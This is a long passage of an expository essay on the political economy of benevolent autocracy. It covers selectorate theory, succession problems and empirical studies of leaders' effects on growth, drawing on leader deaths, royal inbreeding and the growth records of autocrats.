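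Suppose people would produce 100 without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A ruler who wants only revenue would set a 50 percent tax, which cuts output to 50 and brings him 25. He would also pay for roads, but only those that add at least two dollars of output for each dollar he spends, since he gets half of the increase. A well-intentioned ruler would tax only enough to pay for useful projects, and would build many roads that the self-interested ruler would reject.

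The bandit's restraint also depends on how long he expects to stay. Suppose a herd of cattle worth 100 yields 10 a year, of which he takes 5. Seizing the herd would bring him 100 at once, so he will leave it alone only if he expects to rule for more than twenty years, or longer still if he is impatient. A ruler who fears an imminent coup behaves like a roving bandit. This is Olson's main argument for secure rulers, and it conflicts with the argument that the threat of removal keeps selfish leaders honest. The two arguments can be partly reconciled, because the threat helps only if good results can avert it, as in the model of Kartik and colleagues.

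A well-intentioned ruler doesn't need twenty years of security to keep from seizing his subjects' cattle. But if his neighbours are bandits, he may have to tax as heavily as they do to pay for an army.

### Paying the people who keep a leader in office

Olson's bandit seems to rule alone, but real rulers need generals, officials and party bosses. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed with James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith, is about what a leader must give these supporters. *Political Instability as a Source of Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2000) defines the selectorate as everyone who has some chance of a say in who rules, such as the members of a ruling party or all the voters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

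A leader can reward the coalition with public goods that benefit everybody, such as clean water or fair courts, or with private goods for its members, such as import licences or protection from prosecution. The choice depends on the size of the coalition. A government with 100 million dollars to spend might be able to build a water system worth 300 dollars to each citizen. If the coalition has 100 members, the leader can instead give each of them a million dollars in cash, which they would all prefer. If it has a million voters, the cash comes to only 100 dollars each, so a leader with the same motives wins more support by building the water system.

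Supporters in an autocracy are also easy to keep. A general who helps a challenger into power has no guarantee of a place in the new coalition, since the challenger can choose from the whole selectorate. If the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, his chance is roughly W/S. A simplified calculation shows what this is worth to the leader. The challenger can promise at most the whole budget R in the first year, or R/W to each supporter. If next year's money counts for δ times this year's, the incumbent keeps the coalition by paying each member at least

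b = (R/W) × (1 − δ) / (1 − δW/S)

every year. With a budget of 100 million dollars, 100 supporters, a selectorate of 10,000 and δ at 0.9, this comes to about 101,000 dollars each. The leader pays out 10 million and has 90 million left. If the selectorate had only 200 members, a defector would have an even chance of a place under the challenger, and the price would rise to about 182,000 dollars.

The leader can spend the money left over as they choose. Bueno de Mesquita grants that autocrats sometimes use it to promote growth, though he thinks they more often keep it. A well-intentioned autocrat can therefore do a good deal with the surplus, but is in danger when a reform takes something from the coalition. Ending import licences, for example, may enrich the country but ruin the hundred families who hold them, and a challenger can then win those families' support by promising to bring the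 licences back. In this theory, an autocrat who puts public policy ahead of paying supporters is likely to lose office. A leader who wants to govern well for long needs to enlarge the coalition, which in practice means moving towards democracy and making their own removal easier.

Bueno de Mesquita found that the most autocratic leaders of the past two centuries held office for 6.7 years on average, against about 3 years for the most democratic. This fits the theory, although he notes that correlation isn't proof. Democracies also have scheduled elections and coalition governments, which shorten leaders' time in office whether or not their supporters are loyal.

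Peter Turchin, who applies mathematical models to history, criticised *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's popular version of the theory, for assuming that all leaders are selfish and illustrating this with the worst ones. The book opens with Robert Rizzo, the corrupt city manager of Bell, California, who was the best-paid official of his kind in the United States. Turchin questioned how typical Rizzo was. He argued that a theory of universal selfishness cannot explain why John F. Kennedy and George H. W. Bush fought for their country, or why some generations of leaders have behaved much better than others. He also cited a reanalysis of the theory's data by the political scientists Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, in which most of its important results disappeared. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied to Clarke and Stone with a new test in 2008.

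In the comments on Turchin's review, one reader defended the book, which accepts that well-intentioned leaders exist but argues that they tend not to last, much as an employer who pays three times the going wage will tend to lose business to competitors. Turchin answered that Henry Ford doubled his workers' pay and his company became stronger. The theory can still hold if leaders' motives vary, because it is mainly about who stays in power. But Ford's case suggests that generosity sometimes pays for itself. Supporters may also have ideals, and a coalition that believes in the leader's goals will accept less money. The theory does little to explain where such coalitions come from.

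### Frightened advisers and loyal deputies

A leader who is free to govern well still needs to know what is happening. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a dictator frightens people, the less they tell him what they think, so he cannot know how much support he has. He tends to respond by overpaying the groups he relies on and watching everyone more closely, which frightens people further.

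The dilemma affects policy as well as security. Suppose a leader thinks a plan has an even chance of being flawed, and that four advisers would notice a flaw if there were one. If each would speak up 80 percent of the time, and all four stay silent, the chance of a flaw is less than one in 500. If fear has cut that figure to 5 percent, the leader learns almost nothing from their silence, because the chance of a flaw falls only from 50 to 45 percent.

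Wintrobe's classification of dictators includes benevolent ones, called timocrats, who rule with little repression because people are loyal to them. A well-intentioned leader can reduce fear by not punishing critics. But advisers can't see the leader's motives, and anyone who controls their careers can hurt them. They may also worry about the next ruler, who will inherit the records of what they said. A leader can make honesty safer, even for people who don't trust the leader, by giving up some power over those who bring bad news, for instance by appointing judges or statisticians who can't easily be dismissed.

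Leaders face a similar difficulty when choosing deputies. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a ruler who must pick a chief minister while others plot against him. An able minister is better at judging which plotters are strong enough to win, so he knows whom to fight but also when to change sides. Weak rulers in particular therefore prefer mediocre ministers who stay loyal. Alexei Zakharov proposed another mechanism in 2016, in which incompetent ministers defend the current ruler harder because, unlike able ones, they can't expect a job under the next.

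A well-intentioned leader seems to escape this, but whether they do depends on who would succeed them. In the following illustration, a country produces 12 a year with an able minister and 10 with a mediocre one. The able minister raises the leader's annual risk of losing office from 2 to 10 percent. A successor produces the same amount every year, and the totals use a discount rate of 5 percent a year for future output.

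| Yearly output under the next leader | Total value with the able minister | Total value with the mediocre minister |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 168 | 186 |
| 8.25 | 199.5 | 199.5 |
| 10 | 224 | 210 |

A leader who cares only about staying in office picks the mediocre minister in every row. A well-intentioned leader picks the able minister if the next leader would produce more than 8.25. If the leader expects a much worse successor, the mediocre minister is the right choice even for the country. So a well-intentioned leader who feels irreplaceable will make the same appointments as a selfish one. Because successors usually come from among the deputies, ten years of such appointments may make the leader irreplaceable.

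### Handing over

Even a ruler who escapes these pressures is eventually replaced, and the successor takes over the same powers. The Roman Empire is the standard example. From Nerva to Antoninus Pius, four emperors in a row adopted an adult as their heir, and historians generally count the men they chose among the best emperors. Marcus Aurelius, the last of these men, had a son, Commodus, who lived to adulthood and inherited the throne in AD 180. Commodus neglected the government and fought as a gladiator. Conspirators murdered him in 192, and a civil war followed. The four emperors who adopted heirs had no surviving sons, so the series of good emperors owed as much to accident as to wisdom.

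Olson explained why autocracies find it hard to guarantee the succession. A body strong enough to choose the next ruler and impose its choice would also be strong enough to remove the present one, so an absolute ruler can't tolerate it. He thought this was one reason hereditary rule was so common. A king's son is almost never the most talented person available, but hereditary rule at least gives everyone the same expectation about who comes next.

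Naming an heir early has its own danger, which the political scientist John Herz called the crown prince problem in 1952. Ambitious people gather around the heir, and he may not want to wait, but without an heir the ruler's death starts a fight. Mao Zedong's first likely successor, Liu Shaoqi, died in custody after Mao turned on him. The second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing China after an alleged plot. The third, Hua Guofeng, succeeded Mao in 1976, but Deng Xiaoping pushed him aside within a few years.

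Selectorate theory also implies that supporters become more expensive near the end of a ruler's time in power. In the calculation above, the general accepts 101,000 dollars a year instead of a million at once because he expects the payments to continue. If he thinks the ruler will be dead within the year, the ruler has to match the challenger's full offer. An ageing ruler who wants to devote the last years to reform will therefore have less money for it.

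A well-intentioned ruler could tolerate an impatient heir, and might even welcome one, but would find it harder to recognise a good heir. A bad crown prince has every reason to behave well while the ruler can still disinherit him, as does Besley's bad politician before an election. Even if each handover brings in a good ruler 80 percent of the time, the chance that the next three are all good is only about one half. The incumbent-veto model suggests that a bad ruler, once in power, may be very hard to remove.

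These problems give a well-intentioned leader a reason to gather less power than they could use. For example, removing a legislature's control over the budget might raise output from 10 to 12 a year under the present good leader, but lower it from 4 to −4 under a bad one. If half of all later rulers are good, average output under them drops from 7 to 4 a year. The leader's own record would show a total gain of 30 over another fifteen years in office, but average losses of 3 a year under later rulers would cancel that gain within the following ten years.

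They also give the leader a reason to go early. A leader who steps down in good health can see how the successor does, and can still speak up. Leaving also shows the successor's supporters that a person can lose office and live safely afterwards, which makes them less desperate to keep it. George Washington retired in 1797 after two terms as president, and his successors kept to two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. The limit became part of the constitution in 1951. It forces out good presidents as well as bad ones, and in Barro's model voters have no hold over a politician in his last term. A term limit therefore suits a country whose people worry more about entrenched bad leaders than about losing good ones.

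Some leaders have tried to leave gradually. Lee Kuan Yew stepped down as prime minister of Singapore in 1990, after thirty-one years, but stayed in the cabinet until 2011. His successor, Goh Chok Tong, governed until 2004, when he handed over to Lee's son. Lawrence Wong, who is from outside the family, took over in 2024. All four came from the People's Action Party, which has won every general election since 1959. Lee's arrangements have produced orderly handovers, but voters have not yet had to use an election to remove a bad prime minister.

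## Natural experiments: rulers who died in office and rulers who inherited

Many people credit Lee Kuan Yew with Singapore's rise to wealth, but a country's record under a leader also depends on luck, world trade and what earlier leaders left behind. Growth also affects who stays in office. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, cite evidence that American voters re-elect incumbents more often in booms, and that fast growth makes coups less likely.

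Suppose a country normally grows 3 percent a year but shrinks 3 percent in a drought, and its generals overthrow the president after every drought. Growth recovers when the rain returns. Anyone who compared each president's last year with the next president's first would conclude that new presidents add 6 points of growth, even if no president had any effect. Comparing whole terms would not solve the problem, because the presidents who lasted would be the ones who had good weather.

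To measure how leaders affect their countries, researchers need changes of leader that are unrelated to how the country is faring. They can't assign leaders at random, but natural deaths in office and hereditary succession sometimes come close to that.

### Leaders who died in office

Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They studied those who died in office of illness or accident, and left out assassinations because killers may be reacting to events that also affect the economy. After dropping deaths without enough growth data and deaths that came too soon after an earlier one, they had 57 cases. Heart disease was the most common cause of death. Harold Holt of Australia drowned while skin-diving, and Samora Machel of Mozambique died in a plane crash.

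For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died. That is a large change, but growth in poor countries swings widely anyway. If a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of 6 points (a measure of its typical distance from the average), two five-year averages will typically differ by nearly 4 points by chance alone. In a steadier country with a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical difference is only about 1.3 points.

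Jones and Olken therefore judged each change against what was normal for that country. They squared the change, divided it by the squared change that luck would typically produce there, and averaged the result over all 57 deaths. In symbols,

J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

where σ is the standard deviation of the country's annual growth and T is the number of years in each average. Because of the squaring, improvements and declines both count as signs that the leader mattered. If leaders made no difference, J should be about 1. It came to 1.31, a value that luck would reach or exceed about 6 percent of the time. They also ranked each change against those the same country had gone through in other years, a test that doesn't depend on growth following any particular pattern. Luck would produce the result of that test less than 2 percent of the time.

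The amount by which J exceeds 1 gives the size of the effect. If a new leader is no more like the old one than any other leader would be, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average raises growth by

θ = σ × √((J − 1)/T)

With σ at 6 points and T at five years, this is about 1.5 points a year. Roughly one leader in six is at least that good. Ten years under a leader that good would leave a country about 16 percent richer than ten years under an average one. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, as they probably do when they come from the same party or family, the true effect is larger.

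Several checks support the conclusion that the deaths caused the changes. Growth in the preceding years did not predict when leaders would die. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual. When they skipped the first year or two after the death, the ranking test became weaker but the effect was about as large, so it wasn't just the turmoil of a sudden change.

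### Autocrats and democrats

Jones and Olken then divided the leaders using Polity, a dataset that rates how democratic each country is. Six leaders fall into neither group.

| Leaders who died in office | Number | J (about 1 if leaders don't matter) | Chance of so high a J by luck | Average change in yearly growth after the death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 6% | −0.1 points |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2% | +0.4 points |
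| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% | −0.5 points |

Among autocrats, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raises annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. The effect was strongest in regimes without political parties and was also much stronger in those without a legislature. This fits the distinction between personalist regimes and institutionalized autocracies, but only nine of the autocrats ruled without parties. Inflation also changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders, which suggests that autocrats affected the economy partly through their control of the money supply. Jones and Olken found no strong evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict.

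The result for democrats is weak evidence because, as Easterly and Pennings (2017) point out in *Shrinking dictators*, 22 leaders may be too few to reveal an effect. A rough calculation suggests that even if democrats' deaths changed growth as much, relative to their countries' normal swings, as autocrats' deaths seemed to, the J test would miss the effect nearly half the time. This uses the usual standard that luck alone should produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time. The difference between the two groups is also uncertain, since luck alone would produce a gap this large in this direction more than one time in ten.

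The growth figures are another source of doubt. They come from the Penn World Table, which converts national accounts into comparable prices. Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009) compared two successive versions of the table in *Is Newer Better?*. Equatorial Guinea's growth from 1975 to 1999 was the slowest of 40 African countries in the older version and the second fastest in the newer one. The revisions were largest for single years and for small countries. According to Easterly and Pennings, Johnson and his colleagues repeated the leader-death test with the newer version and found that democrats affected growth and autocrats did not.

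Easterly and Pennings later used a different method in *Leader Value Added* (2020), drawing on the growth record of every leader since 1950. Like Jones and Olken, they found more variation in leader quality among autocrats than among democrats. Autocrats probably matter more than democrats, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that leaders matter at all.

### Whether growth rises when an autocrat dies

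If autocrats usually held their countries back, growth should rise when they die. Jones and Olken's 2003 and 2004 drafts reported that it did, but the abstract of the published article doesn't mention it. The article includes only a remark that growth tends to rise slightly and a footnote with the two averages in the last column of the table. The difference between those averages could easily be due to chance.

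Even a clear rise or fall in average growth would not have shown whether autocracy is better than democracy. When an autocrat dies, the successor is usually another autocrat, so the comparison is between two rulers with wide discretion. If good and bad autocrats are equally common, and the next one is as likely to be good as the last, growth will change a lot after individual deaths but hardly at all on average, which is roughly what Jones and Olken found.

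They also looked for signs that power spoils leaders over time. If it did, growth should improve more after the death of a long-serving ruler than after the death of a newer one. Neither the leader's age nor their years in office predicted how growth changed. This counts a little against the view that long rule makes leaders worse, but a sample of 57 cases could miss a moderate effect. The sample also contains only rulers who stayed in office until they died, so it may leave out those who got much worse and were removed first.

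### Assassins who missed

Jones and Olken returned to the assassinations in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). Assassins don't choose their moment at random, but whether they succeed depends a lot on luck. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking. So Jones and Olken compared countries whose leaders had died in an attack with countries whose leaders had survived one.

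Jones and Olken found 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed the target. After the assassination of an autocrat, a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy than after a failed attempt. There was no comparable effect when the target was a democrat. Some of the 13-point difference may arise because surviving an attack gives an autocrat a reason and an excuse to tighten control.

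The result also bears on how leaders are removed, because some autocracies depend on one person's survival rather than on a party or an army. But a gain of 13 points means that killing an autocrat usually led to another autocrat, not to democracy. The study also doesn't show that the new democracies were better governed.

### Kings who inherited

Leader deaths have two limitations as evidence. Nobody measured how good the leaders were, so Jones and Olken had to infer their quality from changes in growth. And although the timing of each death was random, the successor was chosen through politics. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, *Econometrica*, 2025) avoids both problems by studying 339 reigns in thirteen European states between about 1000 and 1800, when most rulers inherited their thrones regardless of their talent for ruling.

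The measure of rulers' talent comes from Frederick Adams Woods, who lectured in biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early twentieth century. Woods used reference works and national histories to grade each ruler's intellect as high, low or in between. He then graded how each state had done during the reign, based on its finances, trade, farming, army, law and order, territory and prestige, and the condition of its people. He rated 123 rulers as capable and 128 as incapable. Capable rulers tended to have successful reigns. Among rulers of the same state, one who was one standard deviation more able than another had a reign about 0.6 standard deviations better.

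That correlation proves little, since the same man assigned both grades. Historians may also call a king clever because his country prospered. Ottinger and Voigtländer needed something that affected a ruler's ability but was unrelated to the state of the country, and they used inbreeding. Europe's ruling families had married their relatives for centuries, which raises the risk of mental and physical impairment in their children. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability that a person's two copies of a gene descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. It is 6.25 percent for the child of first cousins, 12.5 percent for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25 percent for the child of a brother and sister.

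Carlos II of Spain, who died in 1700, had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.4 percent. His parents were uncle and niece, and their ancestors had married one another for generations. He didn't speak until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who took the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9 percent, and Woods thought him enlightened and efficient. Finances, trade and farming improved during his reign. Spain changed in many other ways between the two kings, so the same comparison across 238 reigns with known family trees is more informative.

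Ottinger and Voigtländer first measured how far inbreeding predicted ability. Compared with other rulers of the same state, a ruler one standard deviation more inbred scored 0.31 standard deviations lower on ability. They then measured how far inbreeding predicted the state's performance, which was 0.25 standard deviations lower. If inbreeding harmed states only by making their rulers less able, then a fall of 0.31 in ability caused a fall of 0.25 in performance. The effect of one full standard deviation of ability is therefore

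0.25 / 0.31 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations of state performance.

Economists call this method instrumental variables, and inbreeding is the instrument. On Woods's scale, replacing an incapable ruler with a capable one would move a state more than three quarters of the way from a bad reign to a good one. A one-standard-deviation increase in a ruler's ability also added about 16 percent to a state's territory and 14 percent to its urban population, measures that don't depend on Woods's opinion of the reign.

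### Possible flaws in the royal evidence

The calculation would be wrong if inbreeding went along with bad reigns for some other reason. A royal family in trouble might marry cousins to each other to hold on to its lands, and the child would then be inbred and inherit a struggling state. To avoid this problem, Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the inbreeding that came from marriages further back in the family tree, which they call hidden inbreeding, rather than from the parents' own decision to marry a cousin or niece. The estimate hardly changed, at 0.82. They also found that a state's past performance did not predict the ability of its next ruler.

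The royal families didn't know that inbreeding was dangerous, since scientists didn't accept that it harms people until the twentieth century. Woods believed the opposite, that talented dynasties improved their stock by marrying among themselves. If this belief influenced his grades, he would have rated inbred rulers too highly, which would have hidden the pattern that Ottinger and Voigtländer found.

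Woods's grades are still rough. In Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters*, an assistant regraded the rulers from encyclopedias without using Woods. The assistant could assess 171 rulers, agreed with Woods on 98 and gave the opposite grade to 20. One of the 20 was Peter III of Russia, whose reputation has improved since Woods's time. The main results also hold with the new grades.

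Intellect may not explain the whole effect, because inbreeding also made rulers less emotionally stable. Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that intellect accounts for about three quarters of the damage, but this split is approximate because they had to infer temperament from the adjectives in Woods's short descriptions. The harm also came mainly from the most inbred 30 percent of rulers, so the evidence is stronger on how much harm impaired rulers do than on how much good brilliant ones do.

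Able rulers fought fewer foreign wars but won more of their battles. Cities within their existing borders did not grow faster, and most of the gain in urban population came from acquiring cities outside those borders. Growth in income per head is a better measure of how ordinary people fared. In the six states with usable figures, a ruler one standard deviation more able added about 0.2 percentage points a year to that growth, roughly equal to the average growth rate at the time. But historians pieced the income figures together from scattered records.

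### What parliaments changed

Ottinger and Voigtländer also rated the limits on each ruler's power from 1 to 7, year by year. England's rating dropped from 5 to 1 in 1629, when Charles I dissolved Parliament and began to govern without it. So that a ruler's own behaviour didn't affect the rating, they used the average rating over the period from ten to five years before the reign. They counted a ruler as constrained if that average was above 4.

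An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability added about 14 percent to the state's territory and 16 percent to its urban population if the ruler was unconstrained, but made no detectable difference if the ruler was constrained. Before 1600, the link between the monarch's ability and the state's performance was as strong in England as in France or Spain. It disappeared in England over the next century, during which Parliament fought Charles I and replaced James II.

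The pattern matches what Jones and Olken found for modern autocrats without parties or legislatures, although the method and period are different. But only about 5 percent of the reigns, fewer than twenty, count as constrained, and inbreeding is a weaker instrument when the sample is divided. A second measure, based on how often parliaments met, gave the same result but is available only for whole centuries. The finding would be more convincing if chance had also decided which states acquired strong parliaments.

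### Powerful rulers and good ones

Neither design shows that unconstrained leaders govern better on average, since discretion magnifies the effects of both good and bad leadership. If an autocrat one standard deviation above average adds 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth, a country would be about 50% richer after twenty years under that ruler than under an average one, and about a third poorer under an autocrat equally far below average.

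In the royal data, urban population grew about a fifth more per reign under constrained rulers than under unconstrained rulers when both were of average ability. To match that growth, an unconstrained ruler would have to be more than a standard deviation above average in ability, which is about as high as Woods's grades go. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the rest, because parliaments were strongest in trading countries such as England that might have prospered anyway. There was no clear difference in territory.

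Plato might object that hereditary monarchy is a poor test of his proposal, because it takes whoever is next in line and he wanted rulers chosen for their knowledge and character. There is some evidence that visible traits help identify good rulers. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite a 2011 study by Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol, who extended the leader-death method back to 1875 and found that growth fell especially sharply when an educated leader left office by chance. But education alone is far from enough to pick a permanent ruler.

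Ability is also different from good intentions. Woods tried to leave moral qualities out of his grades for intellect. He judged Maria Theresa, who ruled Austria from 1740 to 1780, able and hard-working. During her reign Austria lost Silesia to Prussia but took land from Poland, and its territory grew by 7 percent overall, which counts in her favour. Poland's losses don't count against her because it isn't one of the thirteen states in the main sample.

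Jones and Olken define a leader's quality as the leader's effect on growth, so Olson's stationary bandit could score as well as a ruler who cares about the public. A well-intentioned ruler would differ from the bandit by stepping down when good government required it. But leaders who stepped down for that reason could not die in office, so none of them are among the 57 leaders in the study.

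## What growth records say about autocrats

Supporters of benevolent autocracy usually point to one country, most often Singapore. Income per person there grew by 6.3 percent a year under Lee Kuan Yew between 1961 and 1990, in the figures Easterly and Pennings use, so the average Singaporean became about six and a half times richer. Critics answer with rulers like Mobutu. Because either side can choose cases that suit it, economists have collected the growth records of hundreds of rulers to see how common successes and failures are. These records cover far more rulers than the studies of sudden deaths do, but they make it harder to tell what a ruler caused.

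### Singapore, Rwanda and Zaire

In 1959 Lee became prime minister of Singapore, a port city with almost no natural resources. His government courted foreign manufacturers, protected property rights and built public housing on a huge scale. It also restricted the press and sued opposition politicians.

Rwanda under Paul Kagame is a more recent example often cited in favour of autocrats. Kagame led the rebel army that ended the 1994 genocide and has been president since 2000. He won 99 percent of the vote in 2024, according to official results. Income per person grew by around 5 percent a year in the decade before the pandemic, although outside researchers have disputed the government's poverty figures.

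Easterly pointed out that people who praise Kagame's growth record rarely compare it with those of other developing countries, which also grew fast between 2003 and 2008. He also noted that economies often shrink sharply during a civil war and grow fast after it. A country whose income halves in a war and recovers over the next ten years grows by 7 percent a year in that decade, but ends it no richer than before the war.

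Mobutu's relatives took $71 million from Zaire's national bank for their own use in 1977. His government nationalised foreign firms, and inflation reached 7,000 percent a year. Rizio and Skali say average income halved under him, but their chart shows a fall from about 6.5 to 5.5 on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to 63 percent.

Countries that give a leader so much power have had rulers like Lee and rulers like Mobutu, so the useful question is how often they get each kind.

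### Why most growth miracles had autocrats

In 2008 the Growth Commission, a World Bank-sponsored group of economists and officials, studied thirteen countries that had grown fast for at least 25 years. It concluded that such growth "requires strong political leadership". Only one of the thirteen, Japan, counts as a democracy by Easterly's definition, which can make autocracy look like the cause of the fast growth.

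Easterly showed why this doesn't follow. He sorted developing countries by their growth in income per person from 1960 to 2008. He counted a country as a big success if its income per person grew by more than 4 percent a year, and as a big failure if it fell by more than 0.5 percent a year.

| | Big failures | Neither | Big successes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 10 | 70 | 9 | 89 |
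| Democracies | 0 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

Nine of the ten big successes were autocracies, which is 90 percent. But only nine of the 89 autocracies were big successes, which is 10 percent. The two figures differ so much because nearly all developing countries were autocracies and very few countries of any kind succeeded. Bayes' theorem connects them:

P(success | autocracy) = P(autocracy | success) × P(success) / P(autocracy) = 0.90 × 0.098 / 0.873 ≈ 0.101

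A country has a 9.8 percent chance of being a big growth success if we know nothing about its government, and a 10.1 percent chance if we know it is an autocracy. All ten big failures were autocracies too, so crediting autocracy with the successes means also blaming it for the failures.

The table can't show whether democracies do better or worse. One of the thirteen democracies succeeded, so a second success would have doubled the rate.

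Easterly suggested that people overestimate autocrats partly because they hear more about the successful ones. Between 1960 and 2008, the *New York Times* published about four times as many articles on a typical successful autocracy as on a typical failed one. Observers also announce economic miracles early, as they did twice for Chile under Augusto Pinochet, for 1977–81 and 1984–89, with a financial crisis and deep slump in between.

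Growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, but differences between rulers seem to explain little of this variation. If they explained most of it, growth would be fairly steady while one autocrat was in office and would shift when another took over. Easterly tested this with 33 autocracies from 1960 to 2004. In a typical year, growth was 6.4 percentage points away from the country's own average and 6.0 points away from the average for the same ruler's time in office. In a second dataset, rulers accounted for more of the total variation, but growth under one ruler was still almost as uneven as growth in the same country over the whole period.

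He thought it more likely that democracies better absorb shocks such as a fall in export prices. But autocracies tend to be poorer, more prone to civil war and more dependent on exporting raw materials, each of which is associated with unsteady growth. When he included all these factors in one analysis, he could no longer tell whether autocracy itself made a difference.

### Counting good and bad autocrats

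Rizio and Skali used growth figures for 133 countries from 1858 to 2010 to try to count how many autocrats did unusually well or badly. They treated a leader as an autocrat if the country scored below 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). This gave them 661 autocrats who had been in office for more than one year.

They calculated how far average growth in office was from a baseline for each of them. An autocrat counted as growth-positive if growth was so far above the baseline that luck would produce such a gap less than 2.5 percent of the time, and as growth-negative if it was equally far below. Even if no ruler had any effect, about 2.5 percent should land in each group.

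| | Expected by chance | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-positive autocrats | 2.5% (about 17) | 3.3% (about 22) |
| Growth-negative autocrats | 2.5% (about 17) | 6.8% (about 45) |

Chance could easily produce 22 good performers when 17 are expected, but not 45 bad ones. Rizio and Skali repeated the count in dozens of ways. They left out short-lived rulers, ignored each ruler's first years, allowed for oil prices and changed the cutoff between autocracy and democracy. They nearly always found significantly more bad performers than chance would produce, but never significantly more good ones.

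The test misses most good autocrats, so this is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Suppose a country's annual growth has a standard deviation of 5 points and a ruler stays for nine years. Average growth in office will typically differ from its true level by about 1.7 points by chance, so the ruler has to beat the baseline by about 3.3 points to count as growth-positive. A ruler who added 1.5 points a year would pass only about one time in seven.

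The test misses moderately bad rulers just as often, so the surplus of bad ones still needs an explanation. Some of it may come from the baseline, which is in effect average growth in years without an autocrat in office. Growth under autocrats was about 0.8 points lower on average, so a typical autocrat was already closer to being classed as growth-negative. A country that grows slowly under every leader, perhaps because it is landlocked and has poor soil, can also add several growth-negative autocrats to the count even if none of them did anything unusual.

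Rizio and Skali then used a regression discontinuity design to test whether growth changed when these rulers took office. They removed each country's average growth and the ups and downs of the world economy, fitted one trend to the five or ten years before the ruler's arrival and another to the years after it, and measured the jump between the two. When growth-negative autocrats arrived, growth fell by between 6.5 and 9.6 percentage points, and chance was an unlikely explanation in all but one version of the test. For growth-positive autocrats they found no significant change, and concluded that these rulers had been "riding the wave" of earlier success.

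The estimates for the good performers were all positive, between 2.8 and 6.1 points, but very imprecise. In the ten-year version the margin of error was about 6 points either way, so the test would usually have missed even a real jump of 3 points, which would transform a poor country. The test therefore can't rule out that good performers inherited their growth, but it doesn't show that they did.

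The result for the bad performers has a different weakness. Rizio and Skali picked these rulers because growth was poor while they were in office, so the data were almost certain to show some fall in growth after they arrived. Autocrats also tend to take power in coups and wars, which damage the economy whoever wins.

### How much of a growth record belongs to the leader

Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate how much each leader contributed to growth, with a method that education researchers use to judge teachers. A teacher whose pupils get high marks may be excellent, or may have had a bright class or a lucky year. Researchers therefore use an adjustment called shrinkage, which moves each teacher's score part of the way towards the average, and moves it further when there are fewer results.

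The method treats a country's growth in a given year as the sum of a leader effect, a country effect that stays the same under every leader, and luck. Easterly and Pennings first subtracted the average growth of the country's region that year, so that a leader got no credit for a worldwide boom. Their estimate of a leader's contribution is then

contribution = ψ × (growth under this leader − γ × growth under the country's other leaders)

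Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well growth under the other leaders reveals the country effect. The shrinkage factor ψ is

ψ = σ²(leader) / [σ²(leader) + (1 − γ) × σ²(country) + σ²(luck) / T]

where T is the leader's years in office and each σ² measures how much that part of growth varies. Easterly and Pennings tested the method with standard deviations of 1.5 points for leaders, 1 for countries and 5 for luck. With γ at one half, ψ is 0.29 for a leader who has been in office for five years and 0.56 for one who has been there for twenty. If growth was 4 points higher than the comparison after both adjustments, the first leader gets credit for about 1.2 points and the second for about 2.25.

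They also created artificial growth records in which they knew every leader's true effect, and compared ways of estimating it. Average growth in office typically missed the true effect by 3.2 points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good missed by 1.5 points, so using the growth record alone was less accurate than ignoring it. Shrinkage still left a large error of 1.3 points. When one leader's average growth was one point higher than another's, the true difference between them was 0.18 points on average.

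The method was applied to 646 leaders who had governed for at least three years since 1950, and it could distinguish only 44 of them from an average leader. Some of the 44 are famous, and others would surprise most people.

| Leader | Years counted | Average growth in office | Estimated contribution per year | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seretse Khama, Botswana | 15 | 9.6% | +3.3 points | 1.3 to 5.2 |
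| Hayato Ikeda, Japan | 4 | 8.7% | +2.8 points | 1.4 to 4.3 |
| Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore | 30 | 6.3% | +2.1 points | 0.7 to 3.5 |
| Dwight Eisenhower, United States | 8 | 1.2% | −1.3 points | −2.4 to −0.3 |
| Mobutu Sese Seko, Zaire | 31 | −3.2% | −2.0 points | −3.6 to −0.3 |

On these figures, Singapore would still have become about three and a half times richer under an average leader, instead of six and a half times. Zaire would have become about 31 percent poorer, instead of 63 percent. So Lee and Mobutu both made a great difference, but each took over a country already heading in the direction people remember him for. Kagame doesn't appear because Easterly and Pennings left out leaders who were still in office after their data ended in 2014.

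Deng Xiaoping, Gary Becker's example of a visionary autocrat, is not among the 44 leaders. China's growth was erratic and was also fast under most of its other leaders. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that leaving him out may be unfair, because a leader who permanently changes a country raises growth under every successor, and their method attributes that growth to the country.

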